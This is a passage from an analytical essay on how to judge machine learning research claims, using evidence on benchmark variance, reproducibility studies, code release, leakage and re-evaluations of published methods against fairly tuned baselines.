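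*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) measured how much different sources of randomness affect benchmark results. It covered five tasks, including image classification and language understanding, and varied one source at a time, training 200 times for each. The split of examples into training and test sets caused the most variation. The network's random starting weights, which researchers vary most often, generally contributed less than half as much variance. Repeating automated searches for good settings from scratch added about as much as the starting weights did. The total noise was about as large as a typical published improvement. On the three classification tasks, the simple formula for the error from a limited test set closely matched the variation measured by resampling the data, which supports using it as a quick check.

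Bouthillier and colleagues also simulated how often common ways of comparing two methods go wrong. Comparing one run of each gave false alarms in about 10% of cases where there was no real difference, and missed about 75% of the improvements large enough to matter. Pairing the runs, with the same data split for both methods, and counting how often the new method won reduced false alarms to about 5% and missed improvements to about 30%. They recommend about 29 paired runs, far more than most papers report.

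Adding seeds helps less than one might expect, because authors usually search for good settings once and then reuse them in every run. If the settings happen to suit one particular data split, all the runs share the same error. The variance of the average of k runs is then

V/k + ((k − 1)/k) × ρ × V,

where V is the variance of a single run and ρ is the average correlation between runs. The first term shrinks as k grows, but the second approaches ρV and stays there. If ρ is 0.5, an average over 100 runs is only as precise as an average over two independent ones. Bouthillier and colleagues found almost exactly this when they varied only the starting weights. Even on the task where it worked best, any number of runs was worth about two runs with everything randomised, including the search for settings. Randomising everything except the search did much better, and 100 such runs took 21 hours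 of computing instead of 1,070.

Using too few runs does the most damage in reinforcement learning, where luck early in training can decide how a run turns out. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) retrained five algorithms 100 times each on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games in which a program gets two to three hours of play per game. Most earlier papers had used three or five runs. They repeatedly drew small samples from the 100 runs to see how much a published score depended on luck. Estimating the median score reliably, which is the benchmark's usual summary, took 50 to 100 runs. Even with 100 runs, an algorithm compared with itself could appear up to 20% better or worse. One published ranking of two algorithms was probably backwards. On a different benchmark, several methods presented as improvements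 had only a 50% to 70% chance of beating the older method on a randomly chosen task.

### What authors report now

Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) report in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that many papers in the field still give only the uncertainty of the average score, which shrinks as researchers add runs even if individual runs remain just as erratic. They trained two standard algorithms 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. On a pendulum swing-up task, 30% of one algorithm's runs failed, and a band of one standard deviation around the average did not include those failures. Results varied much less between runs in their tests of ordinary supervised learning, such as image classification. For most claims about classifiers, the number of test questions therefore probably matters more than the number of seeds.

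Conferences ask authors about error bars. Under the checklist reproduced in *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026), authors should answer yes if they give error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests for at least the results that support their main claims. They should also state which source of variation the error bars capture and whether they show the standard deviation or the standard error. For three runs, the standard deviation is about 1.7 times the standard error, so a reader who confuses the two will misjudge the noise by that factor.

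Some authors acknowledge that they don't report error bars or significance tests. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) reports averages over three seeds and each method's best result, but no error bars. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) reports no hypothesis tests, although its results were consistent across reruns. Two examples can't show how common this is. Error bars are also only weak reassurance when they are reported, since they may capture only the variation from random starting weights.

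### Errors that more data does not shrink

The main objection to judging machine learning claims by these numbers is that such claims often fail for reasons unrelated to sample size. The authors may have compared their method with a poorly tuned baseline, let test data leak into training, or picked settings by looking at the test score. Each of these shifts the result in the authors' favour by an amount that stays the same however much data they collect:

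observed gap = real gap + bias + noise

Suppose a new method is no better than the old one, but its developers tuned it more carefully, which raises its score by 3 points. A test on 500 separate questions per system would show a gap of about 3 points with a standard error of 2.9, and a sensible reader would not be convinced. With 50,000 questions per system, the standard error falls to 0.29, and the false claim that the new method is better becomes overwhelmingly statistically significant.

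In their Atari study, Agarwal and colleagues re-examined a claim that an algorithm called CURL beat an older one called DER. CURL's results came from a different scoring procedure, similar to reporting the best score reached instead of the score at the end of training. When they scored DER the same way, it came out far ahead of CURL's published result. Running each algorithm a hundred times would not have exposed the problem, because the two scores measured different things.

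The objection applies to much of what goes wrong in machine learning. Readers could not have learned from error bars that the hierarchy did not explain the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's score, or that leakage had inflated machine learning's advantage in the civil war studies that Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined.

Bias may even turn a large effect from a good sign into a bad one. In Altmejd and colleagues' data, larger original effects were more likely to replicate, because noise in a reasonably sized study rarely produces a very large effect, but leakage can easily do so. A machine learning result that beats everything else by 20 points could be a breakthrough or a sign that the answers were in the training data, and the size of the margin alone is not enough to tell which. Altmejd and colleagues also caution that their accuracy figures may not apply outside psychology and economics.

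### What the numbers can rule out

Readers can use sample size, effect size and error bars to dismiss, within a few minutes, claims whose margin is no larger than the noise. Such a claim could be true, but the evidence in the paper barely supports it. When outsiders can't retrain a commercial model, they can check the number of test questions but not the seeds or data splits.

The check will rule out fewer bold claims than ordinary ones, because bold claims have large margins by definition. A jump from 70% to 80% on 500 questions is nearly four standard errors, even without pairing the two systems' results question by question. The bold claims that fail the check are mostly based on very small tests or very few runs. On a contest with 30 problems, a jump from 50% to 70% is only 1.6 standard errors if the two systems' results are independent. In reinforcement learning, a large average gain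 over three runs may come from one lucky run.

Failing this check is probably more informative than passing it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 25% of bold claims are sound, and that 95% of the sound ones have a margin well outside the noise. Suppose 80% of the unsound ones do too, because bias inflated their margins. A claim that passes the check then has a 28% chance of holding up, barely above the base rate, while a claim that fails has an 8% chance.

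## The case for judging by openness: full description, released code, authors who answer

The code that produced a result can often reveal problems that error bars can't, such as leakage or a neglected baseline. This is one reason many researchers check whether a paper describes its method fully, whether the authors released their code and data, and whether they answer questions. This openness might be informative even before anyone reads the code, because authors who suspect that a result is fragile have a reason to withhold the means of checking it. Those who share may therefore be more likely to have sound results.

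There is good evidence that openness helps other people check a claim. The evidence that open claims are more often true is much weaker.

### Rebuilding 255 papers from their text

The largest test in machine learning produced Raff's 63.5% success rate. For *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), Raff tried to implement 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017, each proposing at least one new algorithm. He dropped a paper if he saw the authors' code before he had succeeded. He also left out papers by friends, colleagues and advisers, because knowing how they write could have helped him.

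Raff counted a paper as reproduced if code he had written himself confirmed at least 75% of its claims. He allowed for small differences in most results and larger ones in speed, which depends heavily on how efficiently someone has programmed the methods being compared. For example, he accepted a 300-fold speed-up where a paper claimed 700-fold. If a paper compared its method with others, at least 90% of the new method's rankings had to match. Of the papers he tried, 162 passed and 93 failed.

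He then recorded 26 features of each paper, which took about 20 minutes per paper, and tested which ones were associated with success. Ten were significant at the conventional threshold of 0.05:

- readability
- whether the paper was mainly theoretical or mainly empirical
- whether the authors replied to questions
- the difficulty of the algorithm
- the amount of computing needed
- whether the paper specified its hyperparameters (the settings chosen before training)
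- the type of pseudocode (an outline of the program in near-English)
- the topic
- the number of tables per page, with more being better
- the number of equations per page, with fewer being better

The other 16 included several that people often use to judge a paper. Success had no detectable link with the venue (p = 0.342), the year of publication (0.964), the presence of an appendix (0.330), the number of authors (0.497) or the release of code (0.213).

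The table gives the counts for some of these features, with likelihood ratios calculated from them.

| Feature | Papers reproduced | Likelihood ratio | Known before an attempt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameters specified | 138 of 192 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Hyperparameters not specified | 21 of 55 | 0.35 | Yes |
| Mainly empirical | 66 of 80 | 2.7 | Yes |
| Mainly theoretical | 31 of 84 | 0.34 | Yes |
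| Code released (but not used) | 92 of 136 | 1.2 | Yes |
| No code released | 70 of 119 | 0.82 | Yes |
| Implemented after one reading | 45 of 45 | no failures | No |
| Six or more readings needed | 14 of 75 | 0.13 | No |
| Authors replied | 22 of 26 | 6.5 | Only if someone asks |
| Authors did not reply | 1 of 24 | 0.05 | Only if someone asks |

The most predictive features mostly can't be measured until someone has already tried to reproduce the paper. Raff's readability score is the number of times he had to read a paper before he had a mostly complete implementation. People reread papers that they are struggling to reproduce, so the score is partly a record of the outcome. The difficulty score has the same problem, because it depends on how many lines of code the finished program needed. Raff had to guess for papers that he never finished implementing and that had no public code.

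Author replies may be less useful to a funder than they look, because Raff seems to have emailed authors mainly when he was stuck. He reproduced 23 of the 50 papers whose authors he contacted (46%), compared with 139 of the other 205 (68%). A reply may then have supplied the missing detail, and Raff adds that it may also have motivated him more to continue. A funder who emails a general question before anyone has started reproducing the paper shouldn't expect a ratio of 6.5.

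Of the features a reader can check in minutes, specified hyperparameters are the most useful for judging openness. If a result has a 50% chance of being reproduced (the rough estimate for bold claims), Raff's ratios raise it to 60% when the paper specifies its hyperparameters and lower it to 26% when it doesn't. The pattern for pseudocode is less obvious. Raff reproduced 14 of 17 papers whose pseudocode was almost as detailed as real code, and 58 of 79 papers with none, but only 23 of 57 that gave a terse list of steps. He suggests that authors who do without pseudocode explain the method some other way.

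The links with tables (p = 0.010) and equations (p = 0.004) are less certain. Testing 26 features at the 0.05 level should produce about one false positive even if none of them matters. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.002 here. The other eight features pass that stricter threshold, but tables and equations do not.

Raff reproduced none of the ten papers that needed a cluster of computers, although he had access to one. Testing most bold claims about large language models would now require a cluster, so a funder can't learn much about them from his sample, in which 213 of 255 papers needed only a desktop computer.

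### What one person's failures measure

Raff made every attempt himself, so his data reflect a single reader's attempts. He reproduced 27 of 28 papers on deep learning and none of the six on Bayesian methods, but he warns against reading anything into this because he isn't an expert in every topic. He wanted many of the algorithms for a software library he maintains, and some were so well known that lecture notes could help him. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) argue that his 63.5% reproduction rate is probably an overestimate, since someone who implements many related methods gets better at it. Raff tested for an effect of experience, but the year in which he first attempted a paper made no detectable difference (p = 0.674).

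A bigger limitation is that Raff's features predict only whether a paper contains enough information to rebuild the method. Raff writes that he rarely suspected a paper's results of being false. He blames most failures on unclear notation, missing steps, missing hyperparameters, or equations whose derivatives he had to work out himself. A clearly written paper that beat a badly tuned baseline would count as a success if the baseline in his version was tuned just as badly.

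In *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis*, Raff (2021) acknowledges this limitation and uses the same data to study how long reproduction takes. Survival analysis comes from medicine, where researchers use it to study how long patients live. Raff treats a paper as "dying" when he reproduces it and as surviving until then. This seems a fairer description of the work, since one of his attempts succeeded only after four and a half years.

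He could find start and finish dates for 90 of the 162 successes. Half of these took less than about 54 days, but the average was 219 days, and he assumed that he had spent at least that long on each of the 93 failures. He then fitted a model of the form

rate of success at time t = (common rate at time t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …),

where the x's are the features of a paper and the β's are estimated from the data. Each feature multiplies the rate by a fixed factor. Needing only one reading multiplied it by about 4.5, while needing six or more cut it to about a quarter. Released code multiplied it by 1.5, but with so much uncertainty that the true factor could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.8 (p = 0.18).

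When Raff put all the features in one model, specified hyperparameters (p = 0.49), tables (0.86) and equations (0.74) were no longer significant, while readability, pseudocode, difficulty and the split between theory and practice still were. The p-values are approximate, because he had to constrain the model to make it fit and had fewer papers to work with. Still, hyperparameters and tables seem to have been useful signals partly because clear writers tend to include them.

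Raff's model correctly identified which of two papers took longer to reproduce 73% of the time, and a more flexible version did so 80% of the time. Guessing would score 50%. Both versions used the readability score, which isn't available until someone has tried to reproduce the paper, so predictions made before then would be less accurate.

In the flexible model, released code was associated with faster reproduction, even though Raff had not used the code. He suspects that he worked harder on a paper when its authors seemed confident enough to publish their code. If so, releasing code can improve a paper's reproduction record even if its claims are no sounder.

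### What code adds when people use it

Raff reproduced 68% of the papers with released code and 59% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.213), but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 21 points, so a moderate link is possible. His exclusion rule probably inflates the rate for papers with code, though. He excluded a paper if he got stuck and opened its code, but he counted a paper without code as a failure if he couldn't reproduce it.

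Raff's study also can't show how much code helps someone who uses it. Gundersen and colleagues tested this by trying to reproduce 30 highly cited AI papers, ten each from 2012, 2014 and 2016. Eight needed data or hardware that the team could not get. The team spent at most 40 hours on each of the others, and reproduced at least part of 6 of the 7 papers that shared code and data (86%), compared with 5 of the 15 that shared only data (33%).

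The gap is large, but the samples are very small. Fisher's exact test, which is designed for small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.06. The 86% could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 97%, and the 33% anywhere from 15% to 58%. The bar for success was also low, since one of the six papers with code counted as a success with only one of ten experiments completed.

Code quality did not seem to matter. Gundersen and colleagues often succeeded with code that was incomplete, poorly documented or not clearly the version the authors had used. Problems with data mattered more. They failed on all five papers whose dataset did not match the version online, and on all four that did not explain how the authors had split the data for training and testing. Unlike Raff, they did not find that missing hyperparameters made success less likely. But they looked at 20 types of problem in 22 papers, so some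 of these patterns are probably due to chance, and Raff's much larger sample is the better guide on hyperparameters.

RECLAIM's AI agents likewise did better the more the authors had released. The best large-scale evidence comes from social science. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports the reproduction part of the SCORE programme. The team drew 600 papers from 62 journals and found usable data for only about a quarter. Analysts repeated the original analysis wherever they could get or rebuild the data. They counted a reproduction as precise if every statistic matched, and as approximate if every statistic came within 15% of the original and p-values were within 0.05.

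When authors had shared both data and code, 91% of papers reproduced at least approximately and 77% precisely, according to the Center for Open Science. When analysts had to rebuild the dataset from public sources such as census records, the figures were 38% and 11%.

Code accounts for only part of the difference between 91% and 38%. In their accepted manuscript, whose counts differ slightly from the published ones, Miske and colleagues report approximate reproduction for 88% of papers with shared data and code, 73% with shared data alone, and 38% with rebuilt data. Having the data accounts for 35 points of this 50-point gap, and having the code for 15. Code mattered more for precise reproduction, which rose from 43% with data alone to 75% with both. Only about 22 papers shared data without code, so the split is rough.

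Machine learning researchers mostly use public datasets, so the relevant comparison for them is between data alone and data plus code. It suggests that releasing code raises the chance of getting roughly the same result by about 15 percentage points. Gundersen and colleagues' estimate is much larger, at 53 points, but it comes from 22 papers and partly reflects their 40-hour limit, since code saves time. Approximate agreement is also less reassuring in machine learning, because a 15% tolerance would accept 63% as a match for 73%, and most claimed improvements are far smaller than that ten-point difference.

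These comparisons are observational. Papers that share code may come from more careful authors, or from fields where reproduction is easier. Miske and colleagues found higher reproduction rates in economics and political science, where journals more often require sharing. *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?*, WesternU's announcement of the study, says researchers still need to establish whether sharing causes better reproduction.

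### Errors that are visible only in the code

Another argument for openness is that some errors can be impossible to see from the paper alone. In *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning*, an early draft of their work, Kapoor and Narayanan (2021) found 15 recent papers that predicted civil wars and tested the predictions on separate data. Twelve had shared complete code and data, and Kapoor and Narayanan read all 12 papers and their code. They found errors in only four, all of which had leakage. Those four were also the only ones that claimed machine learning beats logistic regression.

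The first paper filled in missing training and test values together, without mentioning that more than 95% of the test values were missing. Two others reused a dataset from the first, with its missing values already filled in, for both training and testing. The fourth gave its model variables, taken from other datasets, that recorded whether a civil war had happened, so the model already had something close to the answer.

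Rerunning the code would not have exposed the errors, because it reproduced the original rankings each time. Kapoor and Narayanan had to read the code to find them. In the one paper where machine learning kept an advantage after they corrected the errors, the gap in AUC shrank from 0.14 to 0.015. In the published version, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, they conclude that every paper in their review claiming a large advantage for complex models failed because of leakage.

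The draft counts errors only in papers that shared everything. Three papers did not, so nobody outside those teams could look for the same mistakes. Kapoor and Narayanan also did not rerun most of the papers where they had spotted no errors, so 4 of 12 is a minimum.

Reading code in this way used to take an expert days, too long for a quick signal, but AI tools have made it faster. AuditOwl, the tool that Iversen and colleagues used to look for the code behind each result in 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers, also compared each paper's description with its code. It raised 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers with code, a median of seven per paper, and rated 388 of them as high or medium severity. Most concerned missing code or code that didn't match the described method. Eleven machine learning researchers checked 120 of the findings and judged 2 of them wrong and 10 trivial.

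A reader could therefore run such a tool on a new claim and get a mostly accurate list of problems. But if the typical paper has seven problems, finding seven hardly distinguishes a claim from its competitors. The kind of problem matters more than the number, because a mismatch in the baseline's settings could overturn a claim, whereas a missing script for a minor table leaves it unverified.

In *ReproRepo*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) collected problems that people had reported when trying to use the code for 1,149 recent machine learning papers. The reports were public on GitHub, the main site for sharing software. Li and colleagues then asked AI agents to find the obstacles from the paper and code alone, without running anything. In about 90% of the papers, the best agent identified at least one problem related to a reported one. That is encouraging, but matching one complaint per paper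 is an easy standard, because an agent that raises many issues will often match one.

Reading the reports on a paper's code page is even quicker, taking only a few minutes. A serious unanswered complaint about the headline result is much stronger evidence than an empty page. A second paper titled *Position*, published in 2026 on making research easier to verify, found very few reports about reproducibility on the code pages of papers from five leading conferences. Most of the code may work, but it is more likely that few people try to reproduce the results and report what happened.

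Conference organisers can require authors to answer. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes an audit in which authors first declare which results their code should reproduce and under what conditions. An AI agent then inspects the code, runs as much of it as its resources allow, and compares the output with the paper. If the organisers approve an issue the agent raises, the authors must respond, and the agent checks again. In one example, the agent ran a script successfully, found that the output did not match the paper, and asked for a correction.

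This procedure gives readers more information than Raff's replies did, because it records the question, the answer and a second check. It also makes replying compulsory, so a reply would no longer distinguish helpful authors. Readers would have to judge whether the answer resolved the problem.

### Checkable claims and true claims

Raff's null result and the 91% from social science measure different things. Miske and colleagues' analysts used the authors' materials, which helped them get the same numbers. Raff ignored the materials and in effect tested whether authors who release code also write papers that are easier to rebuild. The answer was "perhaps slightly". Neither study tested whether open claims are more likely to be true, and the civil war papers show that open papers can still be wrong. All four of the flawed papers had shared complete code and data, so a funder who backed open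 papers would have backed all four.

*A framework for assessing the trustworthiness of scientific research findings* (Nosek, Allison and colleagues, 2026) similarly lists being "evaluable" and having been evaluated as separate components of trustworthiness. Released code makes a claim evaluable.

Social scientists have tested a little more directly whether open papers are more likely to be right. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science* (2026) reanalysed published results in other reasonable ways and found that 72% of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction. Six teams independently tested 12 hypotheses, fixed in advance, about what makes results robust, and robustness did not correlate with data availability. Papers with no obtainable data are presumably missing from this comparison because they couldn't be reanalysed, and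 they might be less robust.

Openness can even make sound research look bad. If outsiders can find errors only in open papers, most known failures will come from open papers, while closed ones stay unverified. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model is a mild example. It was released with its code, which ARC Prize used to replace the hierarchy with an ordinary transformer, and the model's best-known claim did not hold up. Without the code, that failure might not have been found.

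An open claim becomes more credible over time if it survives a lot of scrutiny. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 25 of 100 bold claims are sound, that all 100 have public code, and that other researchers would by now have exposed 60% of the unsound ones. Of the 75 unsound claims, 30 remain unexposed, alongside the 25 sound ones, so a surviving claim has a 45% chance of being sound. If scrutiny exposes only 10% of unsound claims, the chance is 27%, barely above the original 25%.

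The lower figure may be closer to reality for subtle errors. The first civil war paper drew two published critiques, and its authors revised their code in response. Neither critique mentioned the leakage, and it remained in the revised code. One of the critiques was also among the four flawed papers, because its author had reused the dataset with the leakage. A funder should ask what the people who checked the code were looking for, as well as how many there were.

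### When most papers release code

Code release is becoming too common to separate good papers from bad ones. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used language models to read all 56,800 papers published at five leading AI conferences from 2014 to 2024. The share of empirical papers with open code rose from 13% to 69%, and the share with both open code and data rose from 11% to 64%.

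They also estimated that the share of papers that others could reproduce rose from 28% to 64%, but they did not rerun any papers to find out. They took the two success rates from Gundersen and colleagues and applied them to every year. For 2024, 64% of papers had shared code and data and 27% had used open data without sharing code, so the estimate is

0.64 × 86% + 0.27 × 33% ≈ 64%.

The rise therefore comes from more papers sharing code, combined with an assumption that sharing has always helped as much as it did in 7 papers from 2012 to 2016. If the true rate for papers with code and data were 49%, the bottom of its plausible range, the 2024 estimate would be 40%. Coakley and colleagues call the estimate "highly uncertain" and point out that they counted a paper as open if it mentioned a link to code. They did not check whether the link worked or the code was complete. Of the NeurIPS 2025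 papers that Iversen and colleagues audited, 87% had releases, but few of those were complete.

Other counts differ. The 2026 *Position* paper puts the share of papers with public code at around 50% for 2021 to 2025, flat or declining, and notes that another group found only 20% for 2024. The counts depend on which papers people include and whether they look for a link in the text or for working code, which makes public code harder to interpret as a signal.

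Conference checklists, which ask authors whether they have shared code and described their experiments, do not seem to have caused the improvement in documentation. Coakley and colleagues compared trends before and after each conference introduced a checklist. Of 35 combinations of conference and type of documentation, 15 improved faster afterwards, about as many as expected by chance. Authors can also tick the boxes without sharing anything useful.

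If 87% of papers release code, a release can only slightly raise the chance that a claim is sound. Suppose 25 of every 100 claims are sound. Even if all 25 come with code, only 25 of the 87 claims with code are sound, so a claim with code has at most a 29% chance of being sound. Raff's likelihood ratio of 1.2 for released code also gives 29%, and his ratio for missing code lowers the chance only to 21%.

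A stricter version of this signal could predict better, because fewer papers would pass. A reader can check whether the release includes the scripts for the main result, the settings for both the baseline and the new method, and the exact data split. Only 8 of the 100 audited papers had code for everything the tool traced, so complete releases are rare enough that they could be informative. Nobody seems to have measured whether claims with complete releases hold up more often.

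Missing code is hardest to interpret when a company makes the claim. Gundersen and colleagues worry that outsiders can hardly reproduce results about large language models whose developers release neither code nor training data. But a company may keep a working system secret for the same commercial reasons as a disappointing one. If it never releases code, the lack of code for a particular model is no evidence either way. Coakley and colleagues found no consistent difference in documentation between industry and academic conference papers, but they suggest that companies may have become more reluctant to publish the work closest to their products. To judge claims about that work, a funder has to ask for access to the system, or for tests by someone who has had access.

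## The case for judging by breadth of testing and strength of comparison

A paper with complete code and narrow error bars can still mislead if it compares the new method with a weak baseline. Some researchers think most failed architecture claims fail for this reason, or because the authors tested the method only on hand-picked tasks or in small models. Readers should therefore check how widely the authors tested the method and how strong the baselines were.

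The evidence comes mostly from re-evaluations, in which researchers run a group of published methods under the same conditions. These studies take a lot of resources, but they show what share of the claims in an area hold up in a fair comparison.

### Re-evaluations from 2025 and 2026

*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 changes to the transformer that other researchers had proposed since 2020. The team trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model with each change, using the same 23 billion tokens and the same settings, and averaged its scores on 12 standard language tests. The unmodified model's average score varied by about 0.2 points across three training seeds.

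Seven of the changes made no detectable difference and six made the model worse, one of them by 16 points. Six looked like improvements, but only two remained statistically significant after Zhao and colleagues corrected for running 19 tests. When they moved to a model with 3 billion parameters, HybridNorm, one of the two, broke down during training with all three seeds. The other, Softpick, which sets small attention weights to exactly zero, gained just under 1 point at both sizes.

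Even two may be too many. HybridNorm's gain was based on a single run. Softpick had three runs, which allow a stricter test. That test gives a p-value of 0.005, or 0.10 after multiplying by 19 to correct for the number of tests.

Replacing standard attention is a bolder change, and companies have tried it in much larger models. Haohai Sun's *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* explains why the Chinese company MiniMax returned to standard attention after building earlier models on a mixture that needed less computation. In small models, the mixture had matched standard attention on the popular benchmarks of the time, but in larger ones it was clearly worse at questions that take several steps of reasoning. VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* reports that another variant, which saves computation by relating each word only to nearby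 ones, scored 72 on a long-text task, against 90 for standard attention. Outsiders can't check these experiments, but MiniMax was criticising a design it had already used, which makes the account more credible.

A single weak baseline can affect many papers. Optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training, are an example. Many papers claim that a new optimiser trains language models up to twice as fast as AdamW, the standard one. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* that several of these papers ran AdamW with settings from an old recipe for GPT-3. Changing just the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters) made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model, which is as large a gain as most of the newer optimisers claimed. After careful tuning of every method, none was more than 1.4 times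 as fast as AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters the best were only about 1.1 times as fast.

*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2025) compared 11 methods by training about 2,900 models. AdEMAMix and MARS performed best, whereas Wen and colleagues, who searched more widely for good settings in their larger models, found Muon and Soap ahead. Wen and colleagues think the main reason for the difference is that the two teams processed different amounts of text per update. Two careful comparisons can therefore disagree about which method is best, although both found that some methods beat AdamW.

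Claims about new recipes for teaching language models to reason have held up less well. The standard recipe has two stages: training on worked solutions, then reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. Several papers claimed that blending the stages works better. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the advantage to a bug in DeepSpeed, a widely used training program. The bug silently discarded most of each batch of examples when researchers trained the baseline, but it didn't affect the blended methods, which ran on other software. Fixing this bug and a smaller one raised the first stage's average score from 48.3 to 54.0.

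With the repaired first stage, the standard recipe averaged 57.0 on six maths benchmarks, compared with the 53.2 reported for the best of five blended methods. On a second model, Llama, it led by 43.7 to 21.5. One blended method still led on three science and general-knowledge tests, by 62.5 to 59.9. Several of the papers had copied their baseline from the same early paper, so their agreement that blending helps was much weaker evidence than it looked.

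Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, re-tested many such models with the same software. Eight were small versions of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, that had been further trained with reinforcement learning. Only one of the eight, DeepScaleR, became robustly more accurate across benchmarks.

A dispute over a similar group of papers shows the limits of this kind of criticism. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning and found that most understated the model's performance before training. One reported that even random rewards raised a model's maths score by 21 points from a starting score of 49%, but other researchers had measured the same starting model at about 64%. Measured from there, the gain would be roughly 6 points. In the comments on *Incorrect baseline evaluations call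 into question recent LLM*, a version of the same post, a reader objected that a better test procedure might also add 15 points to the trained model's score. Nobody could check this because the trained models had apparently not been released. The reader concluded that the papers offered too little evidence, rather than that they were wrong, and that seems fair.

Such findings may also hold for some models but not others. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-examined several surprising claims about reinforcement learning, including that one training example can work as well as a whole dataset. Most of the evidence came from maths problems and one family of models, Alibaba's Qwen. The researchers hypothesise that the effects depend on how good a model already is at the task.

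### The earlier studies

The same complaint was made before transformers became dominant. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, used automatic searches to tune several language models equally hard. The LSTM, a design from 1997, outperformed newer designs whose developers had claimed records. Gundersen and colleagues mention a 2018 study of image generators in which newer algorithms did not consistently beat the 2014 original.

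*Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, 2019) studied recommender systems, which suggest products or films. It covered 18 papers that proposed deep learning methods at four conference series from 2015 to 2018. Seven could be rerun with the authors' code and data. The study compared these seven with simple methods, such as suggesting whatever similar users had liked, after trying 35 settings for each simple method. The simple methods often beat six of the seven. On one dataset, suggesting the same most popular items to everybody put the right item in the top five 54% of the time, compared with 42% for the neural method. A larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found that simple methods could beat 11 of 12 reproducible methods. Reproducing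 these papers' numbers was therefore not enough to confirm their claims of progress.

Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, and papers in the area claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of decade-old methods. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, tested the methods with the same network and the same effort in searching for good settings, and found that the improvements were marginal at best. Some papers had given the new method a better network than its rivals. Many had used no separate validation data and had chosen settings by test score.

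In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), the best-known study of architectures, Narang, Chung and colleagues reimplemented more than 40 published changes to the transformer in one codebase, using models with about 223 million parameters. They found that most did not meaningfully improve performance. The ones that helped were mostly small changes, changes that made the model bigger or slower, or changes their inventors had developed in the same codebase. To check for mistakes in their own versions, Narang and colleagues wrote to the developers of 12 techniques. Six replied, and all confirmed that the new versions were correct.

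Their results also show how much the choice of task matters. They scored each of 51 variants on language understanding, summarisation, question answering and translation. By a count from their table, 33 variants beat the standard transformer on at least one of the four tasks, but only 6 beat it on all four. One variant, transparent attention, did slightly better than the standard transformer on translation but scored 17 points lower on language understanding. An author who had tested only translation could have published it as an improvement. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) named this problem and showed that, on several common sets of benchmarks, a different choice of tasks can change how the methods rank.

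| Re-evaluation | What they tested | How many kept a clear advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 19 changes to the transformer | 2 at 1.2 billion parameters, 1 at 3 billion |
| Limozin and colleagues | 5 blended training recipes | 0 on maths benchmarks |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues | 8 models with added reinforcement learning | 1 |
| Narang and colleagues | 51 transformer variants | 6 on all four tasks |
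| Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues | 12 neural recommenders | at most 1 |

The rough estimate that a quarter of bold claims hold up assumed that half of all reproducible advantages survive a fair comparison. In these studies no more than one in eight did, so for architectures and training recipes a quarter is probably too high, and one in ten may be closer. But one in ten could be too low, because researchers tend to re-evaluate areas they already distrust, and a disappointing result makes a more interesting paper. The table also uses a strict standard, under which a change that helps on three tasks out of four counts as a failure.

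### How unequal tuning creates a gain

A false gain can arise without dishonesty or a bug. Suppose two methods are equally good, so that across all reasonable settings their scores follow the same bell curve, with an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 2 points. The authors try 50 settings for their own method, because they have spent months developing it, and 2 for the baseline. They then report the best score of each.

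Suppose a paper compares the best of 2 scores for a baseline with the best of 50 for a new method, and both methods' scores follow the same bell curve, with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 2. On average, the best of 2 draws lies 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 50 lies 2.25 above it. The baseline's expected score is therefore 70 + 2 × 0.56, or 71.1, and the new method's is 70 + 2 × 2.25, or 74.5. The paper would report an average gain of 3.4 points even though the two methods perform equally well.

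The new method will almost always come out ahead. All 52 scores come from the same curve, so each is equally likely to be the highest, and 50 of them belong to the new method. The chance is 50/52, or 96%. More tries for the baseline shrink the false gain quickly:

| Settings tried for the baseline | Average false gain | Chance that the new method looks better |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 points | 96% |
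| 5 | 2.2 points | 91% |
| 10 | 1.4 points | 83% |
| 25 | 0.6 points | 67% |
| 50 | 0 | 50% |

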